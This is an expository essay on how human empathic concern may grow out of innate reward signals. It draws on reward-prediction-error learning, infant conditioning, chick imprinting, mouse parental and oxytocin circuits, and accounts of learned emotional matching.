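# How human concern for others develops from innate reward signals

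## Reward signals, learned values and the different meanings of empathy

Psychologists use *prosocial behaviour* for any action that benefits someone else, whatever the motive. Examples include parents getting up at night for a crying child and donors giving blood to patients they will never meet. Such behaviour often goes with *empathic concern*, a feeling for someone in need that is directed at that person's welfare. Sympathy and compassion mean much the same thing. A baby's brain has, from birth, some signals that mark experiences as good or bad. Some accounts in developmental psychology and neuroscience hold that concern for others grows out of what the child learns with the help of these signals.

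According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, but they have no idea of the other baby as someone whose life can go well or badly. Researchers disagree about when real concern begins. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* describes a common view that it begins at about 18 months, while *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* puts the first signs at three months. Genes also can't easily specify a concern for "other people's welfare" when the child has yet to learn the concept.

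Most adults, by contrast, will pay to protect a stranger. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks going to themselves or to an anonymous stranger, and most gave up more for the stranger. Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, replaced money with muscle. Fifty adults chose between resting, which meant six shocks, and squeezing a hand grip hard enough to bring the number down. They chose to squeeze 71% of the time when the shocks were for a stranger and 67% when the shocks were their own, which is no real difference. (The stranger was an accomplice who never received a shock. Six participants had doubts about the story, and leaving them out did not change the main result.)

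People are not always this generous. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which people worked less hard to win money for others than for themselves. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found that people gave more weight to a stranger's pain than to their own when they stood to profit from the shocks, but weighed the two about equally when they were trying to avoid losing money. An account of where concern for others comes from should also explain why it varies between situations.

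### Signal, pleasure, value and principle

People use the word "reward" for several different things. The milk a baby drinks is a reward in the sense of a thing obtained. A *reward signal* is a signal in the brain that strengthens or weakens the thoughts and actions that led to it. An *innate drive* is an inborn circuit that produces such signals, positive or negative, under certain conditions, such as sugar on the tongue or a pinch of the skin. Earlier psychologists used "drive" only for unpleasant states, like hunger, that an animal acts to get rid of; the sense used here covers both positive and negative signals. Taste shows how little learning such a circuit needs. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how human infants lick their lips at something sweet and gape and shake their heads at something bitter, and how apes and even rats make some of the same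 faces.

Pleasure is a third thing, and the evidence that it can be separated from the reward signal surprised the people who found it. In the 1980s Berridge, like most of the field, thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning, produced pleasure in the brain. But rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still showed the normal facial expression of pleasure when they tasted sugar, even though they had lost all interest in eating. Electrical stimulation that released dopamine made rats eat eagerly without showing any more enjoyment than before. In people, the drug L-DOPA raises dopamine without raising ratings of pleasure. Rolls, however, argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the same goal, fixed by genes or by learning, accounts for both wanting and liking, and that the separation is only apparent.

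A person can feel a strong pull to help without enjoying it. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, gives the example of a parent getting up at five in the morning, for the fifth time, to tend to a crying baby. Getting up meets no bodily need of the parent's and is no fun, yet Schultz counts maternal care among the few rewards that seem to be innate.

*Learned value* is how good or bad the brain has come to expect a situation, a person or an idea to be. It differs from a principle that someone consciously holds. A man may visit his aunt on Sundays because he thinks he ought to, even though the visit does not appeal to him at all. Conversely, a person with an addiction may still feel drawn to a drug after sincerely deciding to give it up. Massaccesi and colleagues suggest that a sense of moral obligation may partly explain why their participants worked so hard for a stranger. A helpful act alone therefore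 does not show whether a learned value or a principle motivated it, and experiments that count helpful acts have the same limitation.

### The learning rule

The simplest account of how a learned value forms fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the current learned value of a cue, r is the reward that follows, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. After each experience, V moves a fraction α of the way towards r.

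In a hypothetical example, a baby's mother smiles just before each feed. Each feed counts as a reward of 1, α is 0.3, and the smile has no learned value at first. After three feeds, the mother keeps smiling but no milk follows.

| Smile | Milk follows? | Prediction error | Value of the smile afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.66 |
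| 4 | no | −0.66 | 0.46 |
| 5 | no | −0.46 | 0.32 |
| 6 | no | −0.32 | 0.23 |

The baby learns the most from the first feed because it is the biggest surprise, and would learn nothing from a reward it fully expected. The second half of the table shows *extinction*, in which a learned value fades when the reward it predicted no longer comes.

Newborns learn in roughly this way. In *Classical conditioning in newborn humans 2-48 hours of age*, Blass, Ganchrow and Steiner (1984) stroked babies' foreheads for ten seconds and immediately gave them a little sugar water, eighteen times. The babies began to turn their heads and suck in response to the stroking alone. Babies in a comparison group, who got the sugar 10, 20 or 30 seconds after the stroking, responded far less. When the sugar stopped, the trained babies' responses died away and seven of the eight cried, compared with one of the sixteen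 babies in the two comparison groups. These numbers are tiny, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The crying suggests that a missing reward is unpleasant in itself, as we would expect from the negative errors in the table.

The stroking may not have been a neutral cue, though. In *Olfactory Classical Conditioning in Neonates*, Sullivan, Taborsky-Barba and colleagues (1991) paired a citrus smell with stroking in one-day-old babies, using the stroking as the reward. Gentle touch may well set off an innate drive of its own. If so, a caregiver's touch is rewarding to a baby both for how it feels and for the milk that comes with it.

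The one-line rule is wrong in at least two ways. It treats extinction as unlearning, as if the table's last three rows erased the first three. This assumption is widely thought to be false, and *The computational nature of memory modification* lists the reasons. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue may start again after a wait, after one free reward, or on returning to the place where it first learned, so some of the old association survives. This matters for human attachment because any theory that derives caring from reward must explain why a grown woman may love a mother who has not fed her for thirty years. Perhaps other rewards have maintained the value in the meantime, or perhaps plain extinction is the wrong model for this kind of attachment.

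The table is also a poor guide to the pace of learning, though a fair one to its direction, because the rule takes the learning rate α as given, so that more pairings mean more learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to link a short tone with sugar water. Mice that waited 600 seconds between trials learned in about 9 trials, while mice that waited 60 seconds needed 94. Each pairing therefore taught the first group about ten times as much, and total training time was about the same for both groups. If the result carries over to people, a baby fed every few hours might learn from very few smiles.

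### How value moves back to earlier events

A smile is only one step away from milk, an innate reward, but most things people care about are much further from any innate reward. To explain how people come to value them, the rule needs an extension that computer scientists call *temporal difference learning*. The brain can learn from any sudden change in its own expectations, without waiting for the reward itself.

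Suppose that footsteps on the stairs come before the smile, and that the smile already has a value of 0.66. The footsteps have no value for the baby at first, so when the smile appears, the baby's expectations jump from 0 to 0.66. That jump is a prediction error, even though no milk has arrived yet, and it raises the value of the footsteps to 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.20. The creak of the front door can then gain value from the footsteps. In this way value can spread along a chain of events to a voice or a name, even though none of these could set off an innate drive. The full version also discounts rewards that are further off in time.

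Not every cue that accompanies a reward gains value. When several cues appear together, the prediction error depends on what they jointly predict, a point that *The Dopamine Prediction Error* treats as critical to this kind of model. If the smile already fully predicts the milk, a new bib that appears with it gains no value, because the milk produces no prediction error to learn from.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much as if they signal this error. According to Schultz, they fire a burst within a tenth of a second of a better-than-predicted reward, fire less when a reward is worse than predicted, and don't respond when it is exactly as predicted. As an animal learns, the burst moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* reports a similar shift in people, in a brain wave that appears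 about a third of a second after the event.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced natural reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. Their mice smelled an odour, and then a pulse of light activated these fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. With training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when an expected pulse did not come. Artificial dopamine activity was therefore enough to start building predictions, but the effect was weak, with new responses about 5% of the size of the response to unexpected water. Burke and colleagues interpret dopamine's role differently, proposing that a reward triggers backward learning about which cues tend to come before it. The dispute is unresolved, but both views hold that a cue that reliably comes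 before reward gains value and that dopamine contributes to this. The proposals about human concern mostly depend only on these shared claims.

### Learning what a cue predicts and learning what an action earns

The baby in the table learned that one event predicts another, without having to do anything to get its milk. This is *Pavlovian learning*, named after the Russian physiologist whose dogs came to salivate at a bell. In *instrumental learning*, an action produces a reward, and the reward makes the action more likely to be repeated.

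Infants do this early as well. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* recounts a well-known experiment by DeCasper and Fifer, in which newborns with at most twelve hours' experience of their mothers changed how they sucked on a pacifier when this turned on a recording of the mother's voice. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) found that six-month-olds needed only five minutes to start making more sounds when their sounds made coloured shapes appear on a screen. Both kinds of learning depend on contingency, so the baby would have nothing to learn if the shapes appeared just as often when it was quiet.

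A child can learn to be kind because kindness is rewarded or because other people's happiness has become rewarding in itself. A girl who shares her biscuits because it brings praise may stop when nobody is looking. If she has come to value her little brother's happy face for itself, she has a reason to share in private too. Someone who only sees her share can't tell which motive she has.

### Four responses to someone else's pain

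Singer (2025) says in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* that "empathy" has no agreed meaning. Much confusion comes from using this one word for responses that lead people to do opposite things. A scene on a bus can illustrate four of them.

A small boy on a bus traps his finger in a folding seat and howls. A baby in a pushchair nearby starts to howl too. This is *emotional contagion*: the baby has caught the feeling without grasping that it began with somebody else. Pleasant feelings can spread in the same way, and *What is Sympathy?* gives the example of someone who becomes cheerful on walking into a good party. A man in the next row feels his stomach tighten, puts on his headphones and moves to the back. He feels *personal distress*, his own discomfort at the boy's suffering, and moving away relieves it as well as helping would. A woman across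 the aisle is sorry for the boy and wants his finger to stop hurting. She feels *empathic concern*, and moving away would not give her what she wants. The boy's older sister works out that he is howling mainly because he thinks their mother will be cross with him. She *understands his mind*, an ability that psychologists also call mentalizing or theory of mind, and she could use it to comfort him or to tease him.

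Many neuroscientists use "empathy" only when a person shares another's feeling and knows that the other is its source. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that someone who mistakes a feeling caught from another person for their own will try to deal with their own state, for instance by leaving. *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* describes a study by Lamm and colleagues in which volunteers looked at the faces of people in pain. They reported more concern when they focused on the other person's feelings, and more personal distress when they imagined themselves in that person's place.

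Reward learning explains personal distress fairly easily. If the sound of crying has become unpleasant, any action that ends the unpleasantness, such as putting on headphones, will be reinforced. Concern is harder to explain, because the woman across the aisle wants something for the boy. Some evidence suggests that discomfort alone does not drive effortful help. Participants in the hand-grip experiment found the stranger's shocks less unpleasant than their own, yet worked as hard to prevent them, and those whom the stranger's shocks bothered most did not work noticeably harder than the rest. But Massaccesi and colleagues tested only fifty people, so they could easily have missed a modest link between discomfort and effort.

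### Why caring evolved and how it develops

Evolutionary biologists have well-known explanations of why animals help one another. *Kin selection* favours genes that lead an animal to help its relatives, because relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. *Reciprocity* favours helping those who are likely to return the help.

These evolutionary explanations address why a tendency to care spread through a population, but not what happens in a child's brain between birth and the first time the child comforts a friend. Schultz makes the same distinction for reward: its ultimate function is to pass on genes, while its immediate functions are to make animals learn, approach things and feel. A hungry person wants soup without thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a father can love his daughter without estimating how many genes they share, and the evolutionary history of his love does not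 settle whether he loves her for her own sake.

Adoption shows why the two kinds of explanation need separate evidence. Adoptive parents commonly love children who are not genetically related to them. Kin selection may well be part of the reason humans are capable of parental love, but the mechanisms that produce this love cannot detect genes directly. They depend on sensory information, such as a baby's face and cry and the long routine of feeding and carrying, all of which is also present when the baby is adopted.

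## Inborn signals that respond to other people

The mechanisms behind parental love can't detect genes, and it is hard to see how an inborn mechanism could detect a thought either. Suppose people who felt bad whenever a friend was sad tended to leave more descendants. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that genes almost certainly can't build the obvious mechanism for this, an inborn circuit that switches on at the thought "my friend is sad" and produces a negative reward signal.

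### Why genes cannot point to a thought

A circuit can respond to a thought only if it is connected to the neurons that carry it. But children learn the concepts of a friend and of sadness in a part of the brain whose fine wiring probably starts out more or less random. The neurons that end up carrying these concepts differ from person to person, and even the broad area that handles language varies. An inborn circuit therefore has no fixed place to connect to. Turner, who works on AI safety, reached this conclusion by analogy with engineers who want an AI to value trees but can't say before training where in the network its concept of a tree will be. By the same reasoning, no inborn circuit responds specifically to thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner.

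Genes shape all these thoughts indirectly by building the brain that learns them. They can also connect a circuit to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye sit in predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that sets off a reward signal.

An inborn circuit could be wired to the concept of a person if that concept formed in roughly the same position relative to other concepts in everyone's brain. This might happen if the brain learns edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual position would miss its target, and we would expect blind people to care less about others. This objection rules out only that design, and Turner leaves about a 3% chance that genes have direct access to several thoughts of this kind.

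One reader of Turner's essay objected that the circuits for fear and other bodily states evolved before the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner asked for evidence that the circuits also have access to abstract concepts. Neither position requires genes to specify the concept of an armed person, and both allow learning to connect that concept to fear. The reader and Turner disagree about how much of this connection arises without the genome having to specify it.

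In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safer, asks what such learning would need. He calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, a term for the difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for. In one example, an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. You had to learn everything that lets you understand the remark, including grammar, politics and who Rita is, so genes alone cannot connect the right neurons to an inborn circuit. Learning the connection would require a signal that marks when the circuit should have responded, and something has to produce that signal.

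### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex and other regions that do little of use at first and improve with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the inborn circuits, including those that produce reward signals. For instance, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food more rewarding and reducing fertility.

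The steering part does some simple processing of sights, sounds and smells, but it has no concept of debt or popularity. For example, a mouse doesn't need to know what a bird is to run for cover when a dark patch expands above it, as the shape of a diving bird would.

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) adopt the same division and find support for it in new atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but these are largely copies of the same few types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, with many small groups of cells that each have their own type. We would expect this pattern if one part of the brain ran a general learning method and the other held hundreds of special-purpose circuits. Chen and Macosko include compassion and social bonding among the drives that these circuits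 produce, and they cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. But swallowing and breathing also need special-purpose circuits, and we can't infer from the number of cell types how many of these circuits have anything to do with other people.

The best-known objection to this account comes from behaviour genetics. Twin studies find that people's values are partly heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise from childhood to adulthood. That rise seems odd if genes only set up a few drives before birth and experience did the rest.

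The usual reply is that genes can tune a drive without encoding the values that grow from it. For example, identical twins raised apart might both get an unusually strong reward signal from smiling faces. One might end up running a youth club and the other nursing on a children's ward. Both would care a great deal about children, though no gene specifies either job. The rise with age also makes sense, because children live where their parents choose, while adults can gradually move into surroundings that suit their drives. Some drives also change in strength later, such as at puberty.

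Genes build spines and retinas without ever "locating" them, and critics argue that values should be no different. But a spine forms in much the same way in everybody, while the concept of Rita exists only in people who have met her. Heritability figures can't settle the question, since they would look the same whether genes encoded a value or only adjusted a drive behind it.

### How a chick learns which hen is its mother

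Newly hatched chicks have a small version of the same problem. They need to stay close to their mother, but genes can't contain a description of one particular hen. Chicks manage it through *imprinting*, which McCabe (2019) reviews in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*. A young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object just from being exposed to it early in life. The object is usually the mother in nature, but it may be a coloured box in a laboratory. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, fifteen minutes of exposure can be enough to form the attachment.

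Chicks with no earlier experience of either object tend to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, rather than a box. The head and neck matter most, particularly the arrangement of the eyes and beak. The mechanism that detects these features is very crude, since chicks also approach a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness also approach moving points of light that trace an animal's walk, and that a cat's walk attracts them as much as a hen's. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) found that chicks simply approach things that are red and large.

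Damage to a small region of the forebrain affects chicks' learned preferences more than their inborn one. McCabe reports that when researchers destroyed this region, chicks lost the preferences they had acquired for a box or a cylinder, but chicks that had trained on a stuffed fowl lost only part of their preference for it.

Byrnes proposes a way to join the two, using goslings as an example. During a window of a few hours after hatching, a simple image detector in the steering part responds to anything roughly mother-like. Each time it responds, it sends a teaching signal to neurons that receive the gosling's detailed, learned picture of the world. Those neurons adjust until they respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at, and they stop adjusting when the window closes. Their output runs along a fixed connection back to the steering part, which can now produce a reward signal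 when the gosling is near that object, or even when it plans to approach it. An inborn circuit thus comes to respond to one particular goose, though genes need to supply only a crude detector, a time window and a connection with a known destination.

Byrnes offers this as a sketch of how imprinting could work. In the sketch, learning stops for good when the window closes, which looks wrong, at least for chicks. McCabe describes chicks that imprinted on a green or a blue ball and later, after long exposure to the other ball, came to prefer that one. The first preference then tended to return, in one experiment after three days of isolation. This resembles the way an extinguished response can come back after a wait, and it suggests that a first attachment may survive its replacement.

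The sight of the object also seems to become a reward. In another experiment that McCabe describes, chicks could press a pedal to see either a red or a yellow stimulus. After an hour with one colour, they worked to see it again, although after only fifteen minutes they had preferred the new one. An automatic following response would not explain the pedal pressing. Imprinting shows how an inborn signal can become attached to a particular individual, but this falls far short of concern, because a chick can want to be near a hen without wanting anything for the hen's benefit.

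### Faces and voices in newborn babies

In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) showed newborn babies and newly hatched chicks the same two pictures, a human face and a patterned patch with the same colours and mix of fine and coarse detail. The babies, who can't yet follow anyone, turned towards the face and looked at it for longer. The chicks walked to the face and stood there.

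An influential theory explains such results with two mechanisms. One, called CONSPEC, is an inborn template for a face, little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. The other, CONLERN, learns to recognise individuals. Imprinting works in much the same way, with a crude detector that directs attention and a learning process that identifies individuals.

Critics have pointed out that the babies in most of these studies were already some hours old and had seen faces. Studies of chicks avoid this problem because experimenters can keep them from seeing any face before the test. *Face detection mechanisms* also reports the bias in tortoises, and in human babies within minutes of birth. A second criticism is that newborns may just like patterns with more in the upper half. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that they do prefer simple top-heavy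 shapes, and that by three months this has narrowed to a preference for faces alone. Which explanation is right may not matter much here. Most of the top-heavy things that come close to a newborn's eyes are faces, so even a bias that has nothing to do with people would give the baby a lot of practice with faces.

Voices follow a similar pattern. *Developmental origins of natural sound perception* describes newborns who prefer the calls of living things to artificial sounds, but many studies find no special processing of human speech over the calls of other primates until three or four months. The preference for one particular voice is learned. The newborns who changed their sucking to hear their mothers had probably learned the voice in the womb, as *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* explains. Their sucking is better evidence of reward than a long look, because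 they did something to bring the voice back, whereas a baby may stare at a face without getting any reward signal from it.

Some inborn responses to people may be negative. Many small children are frightened of unfamiliar adults, and Byrnes tentatively suggests a possible mechanism. Simple sights, sounds and smells indicate that an adult is near, which triggers fear by default. The learning part of the brain can override this default if it predicts comfort. If a stranger stays and plays for an hour, the child's prediction changes, and the child is less afraid at the next visit. If this is right, a child who is getting to know someone is partly learning not to fear them.

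### Touch, infant-like faces and cries

Researchers disagree about whether anything about other people is rewarding without learning. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments on humans and animals that used the term "social reward" and found no settled definition. Some scientists count touch and happy faces as things we are born to like. Others think babies learn to like these very early because they come with food and shelter.

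Touch is perhaps more likely to be an inborn reward. In the citrus experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, stroking worked as a reward for one-day-old babies, who had had little time to learn that touch goes with milk. They could still have learned it, though, because their parents had presumably held them at every feed.

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, proposed that a large head, a round face and big eyes, which he called the *baby schema*, make adults want to look after an infant. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* (2009), Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to make these features stronger or weaker. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the more baby-like versions cuter and felt more inclined to take care of them. In a second experiment, *Baby Schema Modulates the Brain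 Reward System in Nulliparous Women* (2009), the same group scanned the brains of 16 women who had no children. More baby-like faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, the forebrain region where dopamine fibres drove learning in the mouse experiment by Campbell and colleagues.

A cute-face detector is the kind of circuit that Turner's argument allows. But these volunteers were adults who had seen babies, dolls and cartoons all their lives, and activity in the nucleus accumbens doesn't show whether a response is inborn. Wanting to look after a baby in a photograph is also different from getting up at night for a real one.

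*Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* describes how a mouse carries a stray pup back to the nest in response to its smell and ultrasonic calls. Human babies also react to crying from birth, but they react by crying themselves. An adult's innate response to a baby's cry is harder to identify because every adult has years of experience with crying. The motive is also hard to determine, since an adult who picks up a crying baby may want the baby to feel better or may want quiet.

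### The neurons behind parental care in mice

The most direct evidence for an inborn drive to look after others comes from mice, in which researchers can switch particular neurons on and off. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. Virgin females usually care for them, and so do males by about the time their own young are born. Wu, Autry and colleagues traced the caring response to neurons that contain the signalling molecule galanin, in a small part of the hypothalamus (*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, 2014).

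Wu and colleagues first killed many of these neurons with a toxin. Of 14 mated males that had lost more than half of them, only 2 behaved like fathers three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that had the same injection but lacked the genetic change that lets it kill the neurons. Virgin females with similar losses stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. The researchers then used light from an optical fibre to activate the neurons in virgin males each time a male touched a pup with his snout. These males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 with it off. With the light on, they also groomed the pups at length but showed no other parental behaviour.

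Virgin male mice attack pups because of chemical signals that they detect with a special organ in the nose. In these experiments, males in which this organ didn't work left pups alone and often looked after them. This fits the idea that inborn circuits rely on the senses, which genes can shape. The same pup can also prompt either attack or care, depending on the sex and history of the mouse. Males still attacked 10 to 12 days after mating, but none did by days 17 to 20, just before the birth, and all of them were paternal by days 25 to 27.

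Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that these neurons form separate pools with different functions. One pool sends fibres to a midbrain area that helps to control movement, and activating it made mice groom pups more. Another sends fibres to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. Activating this pool made mice climb over a barrier to reach pups more often but did not change how they treated the pups, and virgin males that crossed the barrier still attacked them. A third pool reduced the animals' interest in other adults.

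A mouse can be motivated to reach a pup without being disposed to treat it well. Parental care in mice consists of separate parts that normally work together, and there is no reason to assume that human concern is more unified.

The rodent finding also holds, at least in outline, in marmosets, small monkeys that, like humans, share the care of infants within the family. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* reports that damage to part of the same region made marmosets less tolerant of infants that were not their own and reduced the total time they carried infants, while their health and other social behaviour stayed normal. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment in people.

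### Oxytocin and the need for company

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its part in birth and breastfeeding, and it also acts as a signal within the brain. Experiments suggest that it helps to make company rewarding, a narrower role than the "love chemical" of popular accounts.

Mice come to prefer bedding on which they have had companions over bedding on which they were alone. *Social Reward Requires Coordinated Activity of Nucleus Accumbens Oxytocin and Serotonin* (Dölen et al., 2013) found that blocking oxytocin's action in the nucleus accumbens prevented this preference from forming. *Gating of Social Reward by Oxytocin in the Ventral Tegmental Area* (Hung et al., 2017) traced oxytocin fibres from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Activating the fibres made mice more sociable, and silencing them made mice less so. Similar pathways seem to drive paternal care.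 *The same neural pathways promote maternal and paternal behaviors in voles* (Science Codex) reports that inhibiting the connection in voles reduced both paternal care and the release of dopamine while fathers were with their pups.

These results link the presence of another animal to the dopamine system that supports reward learning. When company itself produces a reward signal, the smell and sight of a particular companion can gain value through that learning, as the smile did for the baby waiting for milk.

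Isolation may also create a drive for company. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, found one set of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that becomes active during isolation and another that does so when the animal is reunited with others. The first set acts somewhat like a hunger signal and the second like a fullness signal. Being near other mice did not satisfy the need without touch. The link between touch and reward that seemed plausible in newborn babies therefore has a clearer basis in mice.

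These signals are not yet concern for others. A lonely person wants company, but if that is all he wants, he may be a very poor judge of what his friends need.

### Whether wider concern grew out of parental care

Of the inborn signals discussed so far, parental care comes closest to concern, since it leads an animal to spend effort on what another animal needs. Two writers have built broader theories on it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues in *Braintrust* (2011) that mammals extended the circuits for looking after themselves to their young, and in some species to mates, relatives and friends. The psychologist Stephanie Preston, in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), compares human helping to the way a rodent retrieves a pup. On this view, people should be quickest to help when they know how to help and the other person is helpless and in distress, like an infant.

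The hypothesis is attractive because evolution could have modified an existing parental circuit instead of building a new one. If the circuit's triggers were as loose as those that lead a chick to approach a polecat, it would sometimes respond to a distressed adult. If those responses did more good than harm, selection could have widened the range of triggers further.

Until recently there was little direct evidence that the same neurons were involved in caring for young and comforting adults. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 experiment by Weizhe Hong and colleagues that provides some. Mice that cared for pups the most also tended to comfort stressed adults the most, and general sociability did not explain the link. When the researchers silenced neurons that had been active when the mice were with pups, the mice comforted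 adults less. A pathway from the parental region to the dopamine system controlled both behaviours, and both led to dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

By contrast, Kohl and colleagues saw very little activity in the galanin neurons when mice met other adults. The results may differ because those adults were not in distress. The two experiments may also have picked out partly different cells in the same region.

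Helping can also arise through a pathway outside the parental region. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice that groomed and licked cagemates in pain. They traced this behaviour to a pathway in which the signalling molecule vasopressin acts on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which then sends signals to the midbrain dopamine area. Both pathways feed into the reward system, but this one does not run through the neurons for parenting. The hypothesis may therefore be true of only some helping.

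Familiarity also matters, and infant-likeness doesn't explain why. Thomasy's *Some Rats are More Empathetic Than Others* describes an experiment in which a rat could free a cagemate from a closed box. More than half learned to do it, and pairs that had spent more time together beforehand were more likely to include a helper. The gene for the oxytocin receptor was also more active in the nucleus accumbens of helpers. This is only a correlation, so a rat with more receptors may bond more easily, or bonding may raise the number of receptors. Either way, what the rat had learned about its companion seems to matter as much as any resemblance to a pup.

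The evidence from species other than rodents is much thinner. Only studies in mice have shown that parental neurons control comforting, and the neurons for isolation and reunion have also been found only in mice. The experiments that switch oxytocin pathways on and off used mice and voles. The marmoset work extends the findings on the parental region to primates, but it concerns infants and didn't test whether the region controls comforting of adults. The human evidence comes from newborns looking at faces, students rating photographs, and brain scans that show activity without showing what it causes. Human hypothalamic circuits may well work in a similar way, because this part of the brain is so old, but rodents rely on smell far more than we do, so the cues that trigger the circuits are likely to differ.

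Even if the hypothesis is right about humans, it solves only half of the problem that Turner and Byrnes raised. An inborn circuit could respond to a sobbing adult's face and voice, and perhaps to a posture like a child's. A letter in which a friend mentions that her father has died contains none of these cues. The reader has to understand the sentence before feeling anything, and a detector for infants and cries can't respond to writing unless something has connected the detector to what the words mean.

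## How another's distress becomes distressing

The friend's letter can sadden its reader only if something already connects other people's grief to the reader's own feelings. The simplest such connection is emotional contagion, and researchers have two main explanations for how it arises.

Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed the *perception-action model* in *Empathy* (2002). It holds that when you attend to another person's state, your brain automatically activates its own representations of that state, which set off matching changes in your body. For example, watching a man hit his thumb with a hammer activates your brain's representation of pain, and you wince unless something inhibits the response. On this view, many species inherit a nervous system that produces this matching. It may have spread among mammals partly because parents who were distressed by their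 young's distress looked after them better.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, agrees that people match others' emotions automatically but argues that they learn to do so. In this account, called *learned matching*, the brain links the sight or sound of an emotion to the feeling of it because the two have often occurred together. Babies learn to link a smile to milk through the same ordinary process of association. The process is not innately biased toward matching, so a child who happened to feel pleasure whenever other people cried would learn to enjoy their crying.

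Preston and de Waal also give experience a large role. They expect people to respond more strongly to kinds of distress they have been through themselves. The remaining disagreement is about whether we are born with any link between other people's emotions and our own.

### How association could build the link

Heyes describes three kinds of experience that could make another's distress distressing. The earliest is hearing oneself cry. A hungry baby feels bad, cries and hears the crying many times in the first days of life, so the sound gradually takes on a negative learned value. Another baby's cry sounds much the same, so it also brings on distress, and the listening baby starts to cry. A cue normally has to come before the thing it predicts. The hunger starts before the crying, but it lasts as long as the crying does, so each wail still comes before more of the bad feeling.

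A baby can hear its own cry and see its own clenched fist, but it can't see its own frown, so it needs other people to learn what a frown looks like. One chance to learn this comes when several people feel the same thing at once. If a balloon bursts at a birthday party, each child feels fright while looking at frightened faces. Heyes uses such shared experiences to explain why dogs seem to catch their owners' emotions, since a dog and its owner jump at the same bangs and look forward to the same visitors.

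Babies also learn from caregivers who imitate them. A baby scowls, its father scowls back, and the baby sees a scowl while feeling cross. Heyes cites studies of Western families in which babies spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. The two matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the adult was copying the baby. At those rates, a baby awake for eight hours a day would be copied about 250 times, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different samples. Mothers copy anger and sadness as well as joy.

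If this account is right, it avoids part of Turner's problem, because genes don't have to locate anyone's concept of sadness and need only supply the capacity to feel distress, working senses and a general ability to learn associations. Words could then become distressing by association, much as the footsteps on the stairs gained value from the smile. A child who often hears "she's sad" while looking at a tearful face may come to feel some distress at the words alone, and later when reading about someone's sadness in a letter.

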